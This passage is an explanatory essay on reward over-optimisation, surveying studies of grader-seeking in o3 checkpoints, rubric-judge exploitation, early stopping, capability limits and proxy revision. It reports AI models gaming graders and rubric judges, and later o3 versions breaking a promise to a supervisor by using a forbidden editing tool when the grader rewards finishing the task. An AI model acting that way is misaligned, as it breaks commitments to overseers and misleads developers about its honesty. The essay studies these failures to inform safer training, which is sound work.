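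Where a proxy makes its mistakes also matters. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), when a proxy reversed the order of the best replies, results looked acceptable under weak optimisation but collapsed under strong optimisation. A proxy that ranked the top 10% correctly worked almost as well as a perfect one, even if it misjudged the rest. A learner that has missed honest advice could easily misrank the best replies, because it has no way to rank the most comforting ones by how honest they are. An averaged concept could also misrank them, since it may give its highest score to a blend that belongs to no cluster.

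### Learning to please the grader

The cases under a value word may share no feature that a learner can easily detect. But all the replies rewarded in training share the grader's approval. A model that can predict the grader's verdicts could use those predictions instead of learning each cluster.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models do this. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained pairs of copies on thousands of invented documents about different parties' preferences. In one pair, the first copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and company leaders who preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy used the quotation marks that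 the grader in its own documents preferred, the model was following the grader rather than the company leaders.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, averaged over 14 coding tests. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

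| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise less often than the early version when the grader rewarded honesty, but more than twice as often when the grader rewarded finishing the task. A developer who compared them only in the first condition would have concluded that the later version was more honest.

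The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and weaker or uncertain on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions might have absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the results. They also tested models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding habit, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

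A developer can normally correct a learner that has missed a cluster by adding examples from it. This may not work for a model that follows the grader, because it already answers correctly whenever the grader is right and it predicts the grader correctly. The experiments do not show whether models are more likely to follow the grader when a word has many clusters. Researchers could test this by rewarding one group of models for a single feature and another for several unrelated features, then comparing how strongly each group follows the grader.

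### Does scoring each cluster separately help?

A developer could give each cluster its own criterion instead of training one score for "kind". In a rubric, a judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria.

If comfort has a weight of 2 and help and honest advice each have a weight of 1, a reply that offers only comfort and help scores 3/4. The judge checks for each quality separately, so it doesn't have to blend them. But the reward adds them up, so a model can make up for a lack of honesty with other qualities. The reward also ignores any cluster that nobody included.

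Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria that a model had newly met since the previous check, according to the training judge, and calculated the share, by weight, that three stronger judges all rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected |
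|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong judge, science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

In a third of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several required parts even though a part was missing. A better judge made far fewer mistakes but still made some. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test system that plants known biases in a judge, so that researchers can study how such biases lead models to exploit the judge during training.

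A better judge also did not fix gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge, but judges assessing overall quality without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes, although accuracy may instead have fallen because longer answers make more claims, any of which could be wrong.

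Yang and colleagues randomly removed 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all replies to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfied only one criterion then added nothing to the score whenever that criterion was missing. For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

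The method hardly changed peak scores during training, so it mainly reduced the later decline. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the replies did slightly worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and the method has a 50% chance of removing each one, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. A developer who did this for a value word would need to know which criteria belong to the same cluster.

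Another approach is to combine the scores of several reward models, since each may have learned different features of a word. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, because models can share the same mistakes.

Separate scores have therefore helped in some experiments, especially with a good judge and varied criteria. But the main comparisons in the two rubric studies did not include a model trained on the same material with a single score, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from separating the scores.

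### Stopping early

If true reward rises before it falls, a developer could stop optimising near the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

They explain the fall geometrically. Suppose an assistant has one hour to spend with a client. The true value is the hours of practical help plus half the hours of comfort, but the proxy counts only comfort. The assistant starts with 30 minutes of help, 6 minutes of comfort and 24 unused minutes, for a true value of 0.55. Filling the unused time with comfort raises the true value to 0.75. After that, more comfort leaves less time for help, so the true value falls, reaching 0.5 when the whole hour is spent on comfort.

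If we plot help against comfort, the proxy and the true value each rise fastest in one direction. In this example, the angle between the two directions is about 63 degrees. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate.

With θ = 63°, the threshold is 0.89 of the greatest rate. The proxy rises at the full rate while there is unused time. Once the assistant has to give up help, the rate falls to 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the process exactly at the peak. If the developer wrongly thought the angle was at most 40°, the threshold would be 0.64, and the assistant would continue until it provided no help.

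The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it was cautious and lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It requires a reliable upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating with expert judgements. For a value word, the experts would have to consider all the clusters, including any that the learner had missed.

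Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less compute. They had a model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed as the model learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges gave their highest scores. But those judges used the same rubric, so these results give no reason to expect the gap to warn about a cluster that the rubric leaves out.

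### Restricting capability

Besides stopping training early, a developer could limit what the model is able to do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable agent with a fixed goal will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. They use "catastrophe" to mean a result well below what people would get from an agent that knew nothing about the world or their wishes. Such an agent, like an untrained robot that just falls over, is useless but mostly harmless.

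They proved that, under their assumptions, a safe goal needs at least D/a bits of information. The term a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and that of an agent maximising an arbitrary goal. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, a safe goal then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

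That would be easy to supply, so the argument depends on the real numbers being far larger. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between them, so the groups are much like the unrelated clusters of a value word. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information requirement would stay just as large if the outcomes in each group were either all achievable or all out of reach. But an agent that cannot provide one kind of help can often provide a similar kind. The more often it can, the less information the bound requires.

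They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. As long as some of the best uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others, even a little information can support a useful goal if the agent optimises weakly enough. Developers can limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to the original or by stopping training early. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

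All of this applies to goals that judge outcomes regardless of how they came about. Training a model to imitate people's actions does not give it such a goal. Words like "honest" and "kind" also evaluate what someone does and why, so a score based only on outcomes would leave out part of their meaning.

### Revising the proxy

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second main result, the person can change the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource used to raise that attribute slightly. In the website example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to increase first.

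On the route in the table, all four sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5). Beyond that point, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, and optimising the old proxy further does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement for small enough changes. A person who updates the proxy often enough can sustain the improvement until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as the least sensitive one in the proxy.

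The guarantee assumes that the robot wastes nothing, so the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy as much as possible. A wasteful robot might destroy most of the website's diversity for a tiny increase in revenue. If the designers could not rule this out, the only safe choice would be to turn the robot off immediately. The guarantee also requires that the robot change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and that it not stop them from changing the proxy.

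Another option is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes. Any increase in a suitable proxy then raises true utility. But in the website example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement, so true utility stays at 16.

Combining the two methods works better in theory. At each update, the person puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds the others fixed. Suppose the website has reached (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where true utility is 19.2. If the proxy can include only two attributes, choosing the most sensitive ones no longer guarantees improvement, because three are tied for most sensitive. With the combined method, the robot can trade some of the fourth attribute for more of one of the others, and repeated updates bring true utility to its maximum of 20.

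Developers revise a proxy by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research by Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time. If the people giving the new judgements look only for comfort and practical help, the model can become less honest with every round. To notice this, they would need to check the model's highest-scoring replies for qualities that the current proxy ignores, since strong optimisation may have reduced those qualities the most.
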